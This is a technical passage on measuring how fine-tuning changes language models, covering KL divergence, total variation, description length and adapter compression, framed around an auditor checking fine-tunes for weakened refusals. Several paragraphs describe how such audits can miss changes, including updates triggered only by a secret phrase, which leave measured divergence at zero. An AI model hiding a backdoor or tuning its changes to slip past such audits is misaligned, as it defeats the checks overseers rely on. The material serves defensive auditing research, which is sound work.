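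Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful training data. The models still complied with 53% to 55% of harmful requests, compared with 63% to 83% after fine-tuning on random examples, so avoiding an obvious conflict at the start evidently isn't enough. This is only indirect evidence on orthogonality, because a gradient can differ from harmful gradients and still have a substantial projection onto the sensitive space. If sensitive directions are general learning directions, as Ponkshe and colleagues argue, useful fine-tuning would probably move the model along them from the first step, and the simpler t² rule would apply.

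If the base model is assumed to be ideal at every skill, any change in its answers counts as a loss, because KL divergence is never negative. Suppose the ideal is to refuse every time, and fine-tuning raises *w* from 4 to 5, which increases the probability of refusal from 0.982 to 0.993. This is an improvement, but it counts as 0.0066 nats of degradation. Real models have room to improve, and in the EMERGE benchmark good training answers made deception rarer.

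An appendix by Springer and colleagues weakens the assumption. The weaker version requires only that, for every small update, the loss of utility is at least ½ΔθᵀFΔθ minus a third-order term. The base model can then differ from the ideal, but it must still be a local optimum. If utility had any slope there, a small step uphill would raise it and violate the requirement. The theory therefore assumes that a little more training would not make the model safer in any direction.

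The proof has a gap even when all the assumptions hold. The quadratic formula can leave an error of up to the cube of the update's length. Since that length grows with *t*, the error can be of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ when *t* is small. In the two-weight model, changing the refusal logit from 4 − v to 4 − v + u²/2 breaks the fourth-power law. The new term has no slope at the start, so F, the path of training and all three conditions stay the same. But u²/2 and *v* are both about t²/2 and nearly cancel, so the refusal logit changes by only about t⁴/8. The KL divergence then grows with the eighth power of *t*, which is far slower at first than the fourth power. The law would need a further condition that rules out such cancellation.

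## Divergence between output distributions

Fisher information estimates how far a small update moves a model's output probabilities. Comparing the original and fine-tuned models' probabilities on the same prompts measures that movement directly, for updates of any size. Reparameterization can't distort the result, because two models that give the same probabilities have a divergence of zero whatever their weights are. The drawback is that the result describes only the chosen prompts.

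Forward KL, defined earlier, averages the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities over the base model's responses. Reverse KL averages it over the fine-tuned model's responses:

KL(fine-tuned ‖ base) = Σ P_fine-tuned(y) · ln [ P_fine-tuned(y) / P_base(y) ]

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability:

TV = ½ Σ | P_base(y) − P_fine-tuned(y) |

Total variation is the easiest of these to interpret. It is the largest change in the probability of any set of responses, such as all refusals. It ranges from 0 to 1 and doesn't depend on the order in which the two models are compared.

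### Gained and lost behaviors

The table shows how the measures treat five changes, each on a single prompt with two kinds of response.

| Change | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal falls from 0.99 to 0.90 | 0.071 | 0.144 | 0.09 |
| Refusal falls from 0.99 to 0.01 | 4.50 | 4.50 | 0.98 |
| Two greetings go from 50/50 to 60/40 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.10 |
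| A behavior goes from one in a billion to 1% | 0.010 | 0.151 | 0.01 |
| A behavior goes from 1% to one in a billion | 0.151 | 0.010 | 0.01 |

Forward KL is more sensitive to behaviors that the model has lost, and reverse KL to behaviors it has gained. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes a model that behaves like a Llama 2 chat model 99% of the time and outputs one bizarre string of tokens the other 1%. The chat model's log-probability for that string is about −1,340, so the reverse KL is 0.01 × (ln 0.01 + 1,340), or 13.35 nats. The forward KL is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats. An auditor worried about new misbehavior should therefore not rely on forward KL alone.

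The names "forward KL" and "reverse KL" also cause confusion because researchers use them for training objectives. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) describes supervised fine-tuning as minimizing forward KL and reinforcement learning as minimizing reverse KL. Both divergences compare the model being trained with an ideal policy for the new task, not with the base model.

### From tokens to whole responses

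The KL of a whole response is the sum of the KLs at each token:

KL(response) = Σₜ E[ KL(next-token probabilities at position t) ]

The average is over the beginnings of responses, sampled from the base model for forward KL and from the fine-tuned model for reverse KL. The total variation of the whole response is at most the sum of the per-token values and can be much smaller, whereas for KL the two are equal.

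Pinsker's inequality links the two measures:

TV ≤ √(KL / 2)

If the KL on a prompt is 0.02 nats per response, no event's probability can have changed by more than √0.01, or 0.1. The greetings in the table come very close to this limit. But the limit applies to the absolute change, and a small absolute change can be a large relative one. With a forward KL of 0.02 nats, a model that complied with a dangerous request 1% of the time before fine-tuning could comply 4.4% of the time afterward.

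Many papers report KL as an average per token, which can look small even when the total is large. At 0.01 nats per token, a 200-token response has a KL of 2 nats. Pinsker's inequality then bounds the total variation distance by 1, which is already its maximum, so the bound rules nothing out. With a KL of 2 nats, the refusal rate could fall from 98% to 12%.

A per-token average also hides where in a response the change occurs. *SafeCOMM* (2025) compared three models fine-tuned on telecommunications text with counterparts that had no safety training. On unsafe prompts, the KL was high for the first few tokens and then dropped quickly, so a model might begin with a refusal and then comply. The first few tokens can determine what kind of response follows. If the first token contributes 4.5 nats and the other 199 contribute none, the average is only 0.0225 nats per token.

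### Estimating a divergence from samples

Researchers estimate KL from samples because they can't list every possible response. The plain method, described earlier, averages the log-ratios of sampled responses. Suppose the refusal rate falls from 0.99 to 0.90. For the forward KL, each refusal sampled from the base model then has a log-ratio of 0.095, and each compliant answer has a log-ratio of −2.30. The true KL is 0.071, but ten sampled responses are all refusals about 90% of the time, which gives an estimate of 0.095. Nine refusals and one compliant answer give an estimate of −0.14, although a true KL can't be negative.

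A common fix adds the ratio of the fine-tuned probability to the base probability, minus 1, to each sample's contribution. The added term averages to zero and makes every contribution zero or positive. But in this example a refusal now contributes 0.004 and a compliant answer 6.70, so the average over ten samples will usually be 0.004 and occasionally about 0.67.

In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) propose sampling a response, computing the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions at each position, and adding up the results. They prove that this estimate is correct on average, never negative and never more variable than the plain estimate. In the refusal example, where one token determines the kind of reply, this method gives 0.071 from a single sample.

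They tested the methods on a GPT-2 model fine-tuned to write positive movie reviews, using 512 prompts and 4,000 samples per prompt. The samples came from the fine-tuned model, so this was reverse KL. With one sample per prompt, the plain method and their method both gave 6.76, with standard deviations of 0.16 and 0.11. The common fix gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54, and did worst when the samples included a rare negative review, which was far more likely under the model before fine-tuning.

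The auditor can estimate total variation over whole responses from the same samples the plain method uses. For each response from the base model, the auditor divides its probability under the fine-tuned model by its probability under the base model, then subtracts the result from 1, counting negative values as zero. The average of these values estimates the total variation. Each value lies between 0 and 1, so no single sample can dominate the average.

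The method by Amini and colleagues needs the probability of every token in the vocabulary, which many interfaces do not return. One workaround is to keep the most likely tokens and lump the rest together. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) did this with the 64 most likely tokens and found that using the full vocabulary typically raised KL by only 0.3%.

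KL divergence can miss large changes when it is computed over only the most likely tokens. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) kept the fine-tuned model's ten most likely tokens and rescaled each model's probabilities for those tokens to add up to 1. As they added training examples, KL first fell and then rose sharply as factual accuracy declined. Because of the rescaling, this KL would be zero even if the ten tokens went from 1% of the total probability to 99%, as long as their proportions among themselves stayed the same.

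### RL's Razor

The best-known evidence for KL as a measure of change comes from *RL's Razor* (September 2025), in which Shenfeld and colleagues looked for what predicts how much a model forgets. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. For each task, they compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning that rewarded only success and had no KL penalty. They measured forgetting in the language models with six benchmarks of common sense, knowledge, common misconceptions, instruction-following and programming, and in the robot model with tests of opening and closing drawers.

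The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared those that had learned the new task equally well. Reinforcement learning left the models' earlier abilities nearly intact, while supervised fine-tuning damaged them, most of all after training on mathematics. In a separate test on chemistry, models with up to 14 billion parameters showed the same trade-off between learning the new task and keeping earlier abilities under supervised fine-tuning.

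Comparing many possible predictors takes thousands of runs, so the researchers built a toy task called ParityMNIST. A small network with about half a million weights receives an image of a handwritten digit and must output a digit of the same parity. For a picture of a 4, any even digit is correct. The researchers first trained the network both on this task and on recognizing items of clothing, using 500 images for each task. They then trained it further on digits only and measured how much worse it became at recognizing clothing.

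The toy task has many correct solutions at different distances from the base model. If the base model gives each even digit a probability of 0.2 when given a 4, it is already always correct, and leaving it unchanged gives a KL of zero. One of the supervised runs trained the model to answer 0 for every even digit. That is equally correct, but the reverse KL approaches ln 5, or 1.61 nats, and the forward KL grows without limit as the probabilities of the other four even digits approach zero.

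The study included two supervised labelings, reinforcement learning with and without a KL penalty, and the "oracle" labeling described below. Each had about 500 runs and intermediate checkpoints. The table shows how well a quadratic function of each measure predicted forgetting. All output divergences were measured on the new task.

| Measure | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
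| Total variation | 0.80 |
| L2 distance between output distributions | 0.56 |
| Fisher-weighted L2 weight change | 0.58 |
| Spectral norm of weight change | 0.58 |
| L1 weight change | 0.34 |
| L2 activation change | 0.55 |
| L1 activation change | 0.52 |
| Share of weights changed | not applicable |
| Rank of the update | not applicable |

The last two measures have no value because the sparsity was a rounding artifact and every method produced full-rank updates.

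Two further experiments suggest that the solution a model learns matters more than the training algorithm. In the first, supervised training on an oracle labeling, the closest to the base model in KL divergence of all perfectly accurate labelings, caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In the second, supervised training on the outputs of a model trained with reinforcement learning matched that model's balance of learning and forgetting.

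The table is strong evidence about the toy task but much weaker evidence about fine-tuned language models. In the language models, forward KL reached an R² of 0.71, but it was compared with the other nine or so measures in the toy network. The Fisher-weighted measure was also at a disadvantage if the updates were too large for its quadratic approximation. More importantly, every experiment used forgetting as the outcome. Two models can perform equally well on old tasks but differ in how often they flatter or deceive, and the six benchmarks would miss most of that difference.

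The explanation for the result is also incomplete. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning ends at the successful policy with the smallest *reverse* KL from the base model, but their best predictor of forgetting is *forward* KL. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) notes this mismatch and works out the theory for both directions. The mismatch matters little in the toy task, where the two directions predict forgetting almost equally well. But Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't known why a larger shift on a new task should damage performance on old ones.

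### When a larger KL goes with less forgetting

*Retaining by Doing* (October 2025) reached the same main conclusion about reinforcement learning but found a looser link with KL. Chen and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models on following instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or the arithmetic puzzle Countdown. They then measured the average drop in performance on tasks the models had not been trained on, including mathematics and two safety tests. This measure is slightly closer to dispositions than the one in *RL's Razor*, but the average doesn't show changes in refusals separately.

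Forward KL was estimated for the two smallest models on 100 examples of the new task. "Self-SFT" is supervised fine-tuning on the base model's own correct answers, "SFT" uses a larger model's answers, and GRPO is a reinforcement learning method. Each cell gives the KL, followed by the drop in percentage points.

| Model | Method | IFEval | MMLU | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Self-SFT | 52.4 / 6.9 | 39.3 / 34.6 | 796.7 / 25.3 |
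| | SFT | 61.1 / 26.2 | 48.4 / 28.9 | 1,254.7 / 24.2 |
| | GRPO | 2.6 / 1.6 | 4.1 / 0.3 | 70.6 / −0.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Self-SFT | 25.0 / 3.0 | 3.0 / 14.0 | 896.1 / 19.5 |
| | SFT | 47.8 / 6.2 | 9.2 / 11.9 | 846.6 / 29.5 |
| | GRPO | 1.5 / 0.6 | 0.4 / 0.5 | 34.9 / 0.9 |

The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely points follow a straight line, was 0.52 (an R² of about 0.27). The Spearman correlation of the same 18 pairs was 0.54, so the huge values for Countdown are not why the Pearson correlation is so low.

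Most of the agreement between KL and forgetting comes from GRPO, which had the lowest KL and the smallest drop in all six settings. Between the two kinds of supervised fine-tuning, the one with the larger KL caused more forgetting in only two of the six. KL is an even worse guide to forgetting across tasks. GRPO on Countdown gave the Llama model a KL of 70.6 and slightly improved its other abilities, while supervised fine-tuning on IFEval gave it a KL of 61.1 and lowered them by 26 points. A KL value therefore seems to mean little unless we know which task it came from.

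*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (February 2026), a small study, also failed to reproduce a strong link between per-token KL on the training data and forgetting. It describes training two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on either invented news or biomedical documents. The correlations ranged from −0.55 to 0.54, but each rests on just six models, so even the largest could easily arise by chance. The study is a reason to doubt that the relation is strong in general, but it can't show that there is none.

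The results may differ partly because the studies were designed differently. *RL's Razor* mostly varied the settings of runs that started from one model, while Chen and colleagues pooled tasks and models whose KL values differ by factors of hundreds. An auditor who compares an unknown update with reference fine-tunes of the same base model, on the same prompts, is working under conditions closer to those in *RL's Razor*, which are more favorable to KL.

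### From KL to changed decisions

Felicio's study relates KL to the flip rate, the share of positions in a text where altering a model changes its most likely next token. It covers 802 altered copies of 19 open models, made by methods such as rounding weights to fewer bits, deleting weights or layers, and adding random noise. Each copy and its original predicted the next token at every position of the same texts.

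The flip rate was close to the average total variation per token, without any fitted constant. The ratio between them had a median of 1.05 and lay between 0.89 and 1.29 in 95% of cases. The most likely token can flip only if the total variation at that position is at least half the gap between the original model's top two probabilities. If those are 0.6 and 0.3, the total variation must be at least 0.15.

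Flips could also be predicted from the square root of KL, but the factor relating the two varied fourfold between models and texts. This is mainly because KL was averaged over tokens before the square root was taken. For example, 100 tokens with a total KL of 2 nats have a mean KL of 0.02 nats however the total is distributed. If each token has 0.02 nats, Pinsker's inequality allows the average total variation to be as high as 0.1. If one token has all 2 nats, the average can't exceed 0.01. Text from mathematics problems is closer to the second case than ordinary prose is, because a few uncertain tokens carry most of the divergence.

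This matters most when comparing reports. Felicio took pairs of altered models with clearly different flip rates and checked how often a measure gave the smaller value to the model with more flips. For one model and one set of texts, this happened with KL in 0.2% of pairs. Across different models and texts, it happened in 11% of pairs with KL, compared with 1% with total variation.

These were compressed and perturbed models, not fine-tuned ones, and Felicio warns that fine-tuning needs its own test. Whether flips and total variation are nearly equal depends on the changes moving logits roughly like random noise. Fine-tuning is meant to move them in a particular direction, so the ratio could be quite different. A flip rate also doesn't measure whether the flips matter. At the same KL of 0.10 nats and nearly the same flip rate, one way of deleting weights lowered Gemma-3-4B's score on mathematics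 problems by 33 percentage points, and another raised it by 5.

### What a small KL guarantees

On a given prompt, a small KL divergence per response limits how much the probability of any event can change, by Pinsker's inequality. It also limits the change in any average score with a fixed range. For example, if a judge rates harmfulness from 0 to 1, the average rating can't change by more than the total variation distance between the two models' response distributions.

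The guarantee can fail for quantities without a fixed range. Suppose one response causes a loss of $1 million, and fine-tuning raises its probability from one in 10 million to one in 100,000. The expected loss from that response rises from 10 cents to $10, yet the reverse KL is only about 0.00004 nats. Kwa and colleagues give the general rule that raising a rare response from probability *q* to a much larger but still small probability α adds about α·ln(α/q) nats. This amount is small because the logarithm is multiplied by α, the response's new probability.

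A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the base model's scores are heavy-tailed, another model can have an arbitrarily high average score with a KL arbitrarily close to zero. If the scores are light-tailed, a small KL keeps the average near its original value. They examined two reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning, and found the scores mostly consistent with light tails. The financial or physical damage from an AI system's actions might instead be heavy-tailed.

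Experiments give mixed support for penalizing KL during training as a safeguard. In Bhatia and colleagues' work on opinions, a strong penalty kept stances on immigration in place, while a weaker one let them drift. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that a penalty on forward KL, measured on text like the earlier training data, led to less forgetting than retraining on that text. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, a Qwen model and a Llama model both scored above 80% on instruction following before training on invented news. After training, the Qwen model scored 69.8% with a penalty and 65.8% without one, but the Llama model scored 64.9% with a penalty and 68.1% without one.

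*HarmRLVR* (2025) compared harmful fine-tunes and found that one with a low KL from the base model behaved more harmfully than one with a high KL, so a lower KL does not mean a less harmful model.

### Choosing the prompts

The choice of prompts can matter more than the choice of divergence. An average can hide a rare change, as the earlier trigger example showed, and a common harmless change can outweigh it. If fine-tuning lowers the probability of refusal from 0.99 to 0.01 on only one prompt in 100,000, that adds 0.000045 nats to the average forward KL. If it also changes the choice between two harmless greetings from 50/50 to 60/40 on every prompt, that adds 0.020 nats, about 450 times as much.

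Total variation makes the imbalance worse. The refusal change adds 0.0000098 to the average and the greeting change adds 0.10, about 10,000 times as much. Reverse KL gives nearly the same averages as forward KL here. All of these measures would make the greeting change look like the main result of the fine-tuning.

Looking at the largest KL instead of the average helps only if the sample includes one of the rare prompts. An auditor who draws prompts at random would need about 300,000 for a 95% chance of that. Even then, a high KL is only a reason to read the responses, because a harmless change can produce one just as high.

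Prompts aimed at a particular disposition measure changes in it much more efficiently than ordinary conversations do. *DataShield* (2026) describes fine-tuning models on harmless examples and measuring per-token KL on harmful requests. Models trained on examples selected as unlikely to weaken safety stayed very close to the original model on those requests. An auditor who suspects that fine-tuning has weakened refusals can learn more from the KL on a few hundred harmful requests than from the KL on a million ordinary conversations.

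*RL's Razor* measures KL on the new task because nobody can list everything the model could do before fine-tuning. That is sensible for predicting forgetting, but an auditor may not know what the new task was, and a change on that task is usually intended. For dispositions, it makes more sense to measure KL separately on prompts that resemble the claimed training data, on ordinary requests, and on each kind of situation where a change would be dangerous. Averaging across these groups would dilute a change confined to one of them.

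Such results are easier to interpret when reported with whole-response KL in both directions and the number of tokens. Total variation adds a direct limit on how much any behavior changed. But these measures don't cover triggers the auditor hasn't thought of. If fine-tuning changed the model only on prompts that contain a secret phrase, the KL on all other prompts can be exactly zero.

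## Description length: how many bits the change needs

Description length is the number of bits needed to specify the change that turns the base model into one that behaves like the fine-tuned model. It can be small even when behavior changes a lot. For example, a model that has learned to decline every request behaves differently from the base model on almost every prompt, but the change takes only a few words to describe.

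The measure draws on three older ideas. The first is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given string of symbols. A short program can print a million alternating zeros and ones, but printing the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly takes a program about a million bits long.

In learning, the principle of minimum description length favors the explanation with the smallest total of the bits needed to state it and the bits needed to encode the data using it. An outcome with probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits to encode. Suppose a coin lands heads in 900 of 1,000 tosses. Recording each toss as heads or tails takes 1,000 bits. Stating the number of heads takes about 10 bits, and encoding the tosses with that bias takes about 469 more, so this description is less than half as long.

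Rate–distortion theory gives the fewest bits needed for an approximate copy whose error stays below a chosen level. A perfect record of fair coin tosses takes one bit per toss, but a record that may get 11% of them wrong takes only half a bit per toss. Likewise, a rough copy of a fine-tuning update takes fewer bits than an exact one and may produce the same behavior.

KL divergence is also measured in bits, but it counts the extra bits per response when we encode one model's outputs with the other model's probabilities. If the refusal rate falls from 99% to 1%, forward KL is 6.5 bits per response. Description length counts the change only once, however many responses it affects.

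### Data, parameters, storage and behavior

Papers on the size of a fine-tune may report the amount of training data, the number of trained parameters, the stored size of the update, or the number of bits needed to reproduce the new behavior. These measures can differ greatly. A rank-16 LoRA adapter for Qwen2.5-7B has about 40 million parameters, or about 81 MB at 16 bits each. In one experiment described below, about 2 MB was enough to keep 90% of what such an adapter had gained from training on mathematics problems.

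The training data can give an even tighter upper bound. Anyone who can repeat a training run exactly can rebuild the update from the base model, the examples and a short script, so the update never needs more bits than the examples and script together. An 81 MB adapter trained on 20 short examples can therefore be described in a few kilobytes.

Adapters also hold less than their file size suggests. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measures capacity by training adapters on more and more text until the number of memorized bits stops rising. On a model with 2.2 million parameters, LoRA adapters held 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter, and full fine-tuning held up to about 4. Rank-1 adapters on Qwen2.5 held 2.0 to 2.5. Capacity also depends on the frozen base model. On a randomly initialized model, an adapter held only 0.71 bits per parameter, but adding one trainable number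 to scale the logits raised this to 3.23. These are maximums, and a particular fine-tune may use far less.

Earlier work counted dimensions instead of bits. In 2021 Armen Aghajanyan, Sonal Gupta and Luke Zettlemoyer showed that fine-tuning can be effective when restricted to a low-dimensional subspace of the weights. The smallest number of dimensions that suffices is called the intrinsic dimension. This number doesn't convert directly into bits, because each coordinate might need one bit or 32.

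### Superficial alignment as a claim about program length

In 2023 Chunting Zhou and colleagues found that 1,000 examples could turn a pretrained model into a good instruction follower. They proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, while alignment teaches it which style or format to use with people. Supporters have pointed to how few examples, trained parameters or words of prompting a model needs to follow instructions well. The nearly unchanged effective rank of the weights, also used to argue for superficiality, turned out to be poor evidence. Critics have replied that performance on many tasks keeps improving with much more fine-tuning.

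Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, restated the hypothesis in terms of program length. A task *T* consists of possible inputs, how often each occurs, and a rule for scoring the outputs. The complexity of reaching an average score of δ with the help of a model θ is

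C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : average score of program P, with access to θ, is at least δ }

Without θ, the same definition gives C(T_δ), and the difference between the two is the information the model contains about the task. The hypothesis is that a short program can do many useful tasks only if it uses a pretrained model. The researchers plot the best score they can reach at each program length rather than setting a cutoff for "short".

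They build programs in three ways:

- **From data.** The program holds some training examples, which the model itself has compressed by giving likely text short codes. It unpacks them, fine-tunes the model on them and then answers the test questions.
- **From parameters.** The program holds the weights of a finished LoRA adapter. One version also learns how many directions and how much precision each part of the adapter needs.
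- **From prompts.** The program holds a compressed prompt with a few examples, and sometimes an explanation of the task, and leaves the weights alone.

The length includes the Python script and any data or weights it loads, but not standard software libraries or the computation used to find the program.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested checkpoints of SmolLM3 3B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3 32B from the end of the first stage of pretraining. Before adaptation, these models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits brought Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. The shortest programs mostly use prompts, which require a 3,704-bit script. If this one does, that would leave 654 bits (82 bytes) for the prompt itself. A program 275 times as long, at 1.2 million bits (151 KB), reached 78.4%, and even the longest programs did little better.

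The other tasks gave similar results. In English-to-French translation, 3,992 bits raised Olmo 3 7B's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 22.6 to 34.4. On the instruction-following test IFEval, all three models reached their best scores with a little over 1.25 MB.

These curves help explain why supporters and critics could both have good evidence. A few hundred bytes can bring out most of a model's performance on a task, but the last few points may take far more information than a small training set contains.

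Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared models before and after post-training, the later stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. Pretrained Olmo 3 7B needed 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score of 67.6%, and 25 million to reach its best IFEval score of 68.5%. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference to its scores. SmolLM3's best GSM8K score rose from 58.4% to 82.8% after post-training, and again a very short program was enough. The researchers call this drop in program length a collapse in complexity. They note that post-training for both models included the training data for GSM8K and IFEval, which could explain part of the collapse.

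The collapse means that the information a program once had to supply is now in the weights, not that post-training was a small change. An auditor who wants to describe the fine-tuning needs the length measured from the base model, here up to 5 million bits for the mathematics, rather than the 10,000 bits measured from the finished model.

### Why every estimate is an upper bound

Finding a 4,358-bit program proves that the shortest one has at most 4,358 bits. Proving that no shorter program works would require checking every shorter program. Some of these never finish running, and no general method can identify which. Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable for this reason, and so is task complexity.

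An upper bound can be very loose. The best score for pretrained SmolLM3 on GSM8K came with a program of 50 billion bits (about 6.2 GB), roughly the size of the model's 3 billion weights at 16 bits each. Vergara-Browne and colleagues put their largest training set at 30 million bits. If the training run is exactly repeatable, a program containing the data and training script would rebuild the same weights and be more than 1,000 times shorter. BitDelta, a 2024 method by James Liu and colleagues, also gives a loose bound. It compresses a full fine-tuning update to about one bit per parameter, which for a model of this size is still 3 billion bits, 100 times the size of that training set.

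Description length also depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes every length by at most a fixed amount, but that amount could easily exceed 654 bits, so differences of a few hundred bits between two fine-tunes are hard to interpret.

An auditor can use an upper bound on description length to show that a change is simple, or that a short program brings out a harmful behavior, but not to show that a change is complex or that a behavior is hard to bring out. If one fine-tune appears to need twice as many bits as another, that may be because the search for a short program went better for the other one.

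### The behavioral rate of an adapter

In *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning* (November 2026), David, Caillon and Allauzen estimated description length by compressing finished adapters. They trained LoRA adapters, mostly of rank 16, on base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They rounded each adapter's values to a few levels and, for the smallest files, also removed some of its directions. They loaded the saved result into the base model and tested it without further training. The rate *r* is the file size in bits, including everything needed to read the file, divided by the number of values in the original adapter.

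Let L₀ be the base model's loss on held-out examples, L_raw the loss with the full adapter, and L_r the loss with the compressed one. The share of the gain that survives is

Retain(r) = (L₀ − L_r) / (L₀ − L_raw)

If the loss is 1.00 for the base model, 0.60 with the full adapter, and 0.64 with the compressed adapter, then compression keeps 0.36/0.40, or 90%, of the gain. The behavioral rate R\*(0.90) is the smallest rate tested that keeps at least 90% of the gain.

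Measuring how accurately compression preserves the weights is a shortcut that can give the wrong answer. The table shows results for an adapter that raised Mistral-7B's GSM8K accuracy by 61.5 percentage points.

| Compression method | Bits per value | Relative weight error | GSM8K gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels, one of them zero | 0.63 | 0.88 | 61% |
| Smallest weight error, may drop rows | 0.98 | 0.54 | 3% |
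| Uniform rounding, 1 bit | 1.02 | 0.56 | 86% |
| Smallest weight error, must keep rows | 1.03 | 0.56 | 86% |
| Uniform rounding, 2 bits | 1.97 | 0.31 | 99% |
| Uniform rounding, 4 bits | 3.39 | 0.11 | 101% |

At about one bit per value, uniform rounding kept 86% of the gain, while the method with the lower weight error (0.54 against 0.56) kept 3%. That method saved space by dropping whole rows of the adapter that contributed little to the error but mattered for behavior. When it had to keep every row, it did as well as uniform rounding. This is another case where weight distance doesn't account for curvature.

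The behavioral rate rose when there was more to learn, but only within one kind of data. With the amount of training held fixed, it rose as David and colleagues increased the number of distinct mathematics examples from 2,000 to 32,000. It also rose when they kept 8,000 examples but drew them from more source problems. In a separate test, they taught a model made-up associations that took between 4 and 512 bits to specify, and the behavioral rates did not follow the order of the bit counts.

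A larger change in outputs also did not mean a higher behavioral rate. Across 24 training conditions on Mistral-7B, the rate had a correlation of −0.31 with the number of bits that fine-tuning saved on held-out text. Forward KL had a correlation of 0.978 with those savings, so it would have predicted the rate equally poorly.

The rate also depends on the base model. David and colleagues trained adapters on the same three datasets for seven base models. Labeling items in company financial reports had the lowest rate on every model except Qwen2.5-7B, where mathematics was lower. Keeping 90% of the mathematics gain took 0.41 bits per value on Qwen2.5-7B and 1.03 on the related Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A statistic computed from the gradients of the training examples ranked the rates well on Mistral-7B, with a Spearman correlation of 0.92, but failed on other models. Nobody can yet predict the behavioral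 rate from the dataset and base model alone.

After training, a simple rule worked much better:

R\*(0.90) ≈ α₉₀ / γ

Here α₉₀ is the smallest factor by which we can multiply the update and still keep 90% of the gain, and γ is the fraction of the update's length that one-bit rounding preserves along the update's original direction. If α₉₀ is 0.4 and γ is 0.8, the rule gives 0.5 bits per value. On 42 adapters for five base models that were not used to choose the rule, the typical error was 0.068 bits per value and R² was 0.95. David and colleagues had already measured those rates when they formulated the rule, so it still needs a test on new adapters.

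If the rule holds up, R\* mainly measures how much stronger an update is than it needs to be. Training for 16 times as many steps on the same examples lowered the rate, although the extra steps added no new information. A low rate may therefore mean either that the fine-tune contains little information or that the update is much stronger than necessary.

### A fine-tune that worked better after compression

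Compression can also reverse the effect of a fine-tune. David and colleagues paired each of 32,000 mathematics questions with the worked solution to a different question, but kept the correct final answer. Qwen2.5-7B solved 77.6% of GSM8K before training on this data and 23.7% afterward. They then removed half of the adapter's directions and stored the rest at one bit per value. With the compressed adapter, the model scored 82.9%, above the base model and close to the 83.2% it scored with an adapter trained on the right solutions.

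Most of the damage came from the strongest directions, which lowered accuracy when tested as a separate group. The next strongest raised it, and the weakest had little effect. Much of the recovery came from making the update smaller. If accuracy is approximately quadratic in the update's strength and peaks at 30% of full strength, any strength up to 60% beats the base model. The strongest direction alone scored 42.8% at full precision and 83.2% after one-bit rounding, which also shrinks it. But shrinking the whole update to the length of that one direction left accuracy at 23.9%, so size isn't the full explanation.

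This is awkward for the definition of a behavioral rate. With accuracy in place of loss, the share of the "gain" kept by the compressed adapter is (82.9 − 77.6)/(23.7 − 77.6), or −0.10. The share is negative because the full adapter lowered accuracy while the compressed one raised it slightly. The experiment used deliberately corrupted data, and David and colleagues leave open whether ordinary training mistakes behave the same way.

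They also report that the compressed adapter generalized better than the one trained on correct solutions. On harder mathematics, the compressed adapter kept 97% of the base model's accuracy, while the other kept 44%. Some of this difference probably reflects a change in disposition rather than ability. On multiple-choice questions in high-school mathematics, the adapter trained on correct solutions scored 1.1%, far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The test allowed only 32 tokens for an answer, so a model that had learned to write out its working would rarely reach a letter in time.

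### What a few stored bits can gain

In October 2026, Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, proved a limit on the benefit of a small update. They define its gain as the number of bits the fine-tuned model saves, compared with the base model, when it encodes new examples from the same task. If the update stores at most *C* bits about its training data, then

average gain ≤ min(I, C) + KL₀

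where *I* is the information that the training data carries about the new examples. The last term, which they call prior repair, is what a model could save by learning what such examples look like in general, without any information about the particular task. An update can't pass on more information about its training data than it stores, and *C* limits the gain for that reason.

The experiment used a transformer with 104,194 parameters, trained to solve small regression problems from examples in its input. Each adapter was a few artificial example answers, placed before every input and rounded to one or two bits each. After training on 256 examples, adapters that stored 2, 4, 8 and 16 bits gained 1.1, 1.9, 3.6 and 5.8 bits on blocks of 16 new examples. Prior repair was worth 0.37 bits, so the limits on the gains from the 2-, 4- and 8-bit adapters were 2.37, 4.37 and 8.37 bits. These adapters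 are far simpler than a LoRA adapter on a language model, although the proof covers both.

Even under this bound, a small update can have a large effect on a model's dispositions. Suppose half of all possible training sets teach a model to comply with every request, and the other half teach it to refuse every request. The base model complies 1% of the time. One stored bit records which policy the training set taught. On a block of 16 new requests, that update saves about 106 bits if the policy is to comply and almost nothing if it is to refuse, for an average of about 53. Prior repair accounts for 52 of those 53 bits. The bound allows this because it limits how much an update can convey about the details of its training data, and a broad policy contains hardly any of those details.

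### Large changes with short descriptions

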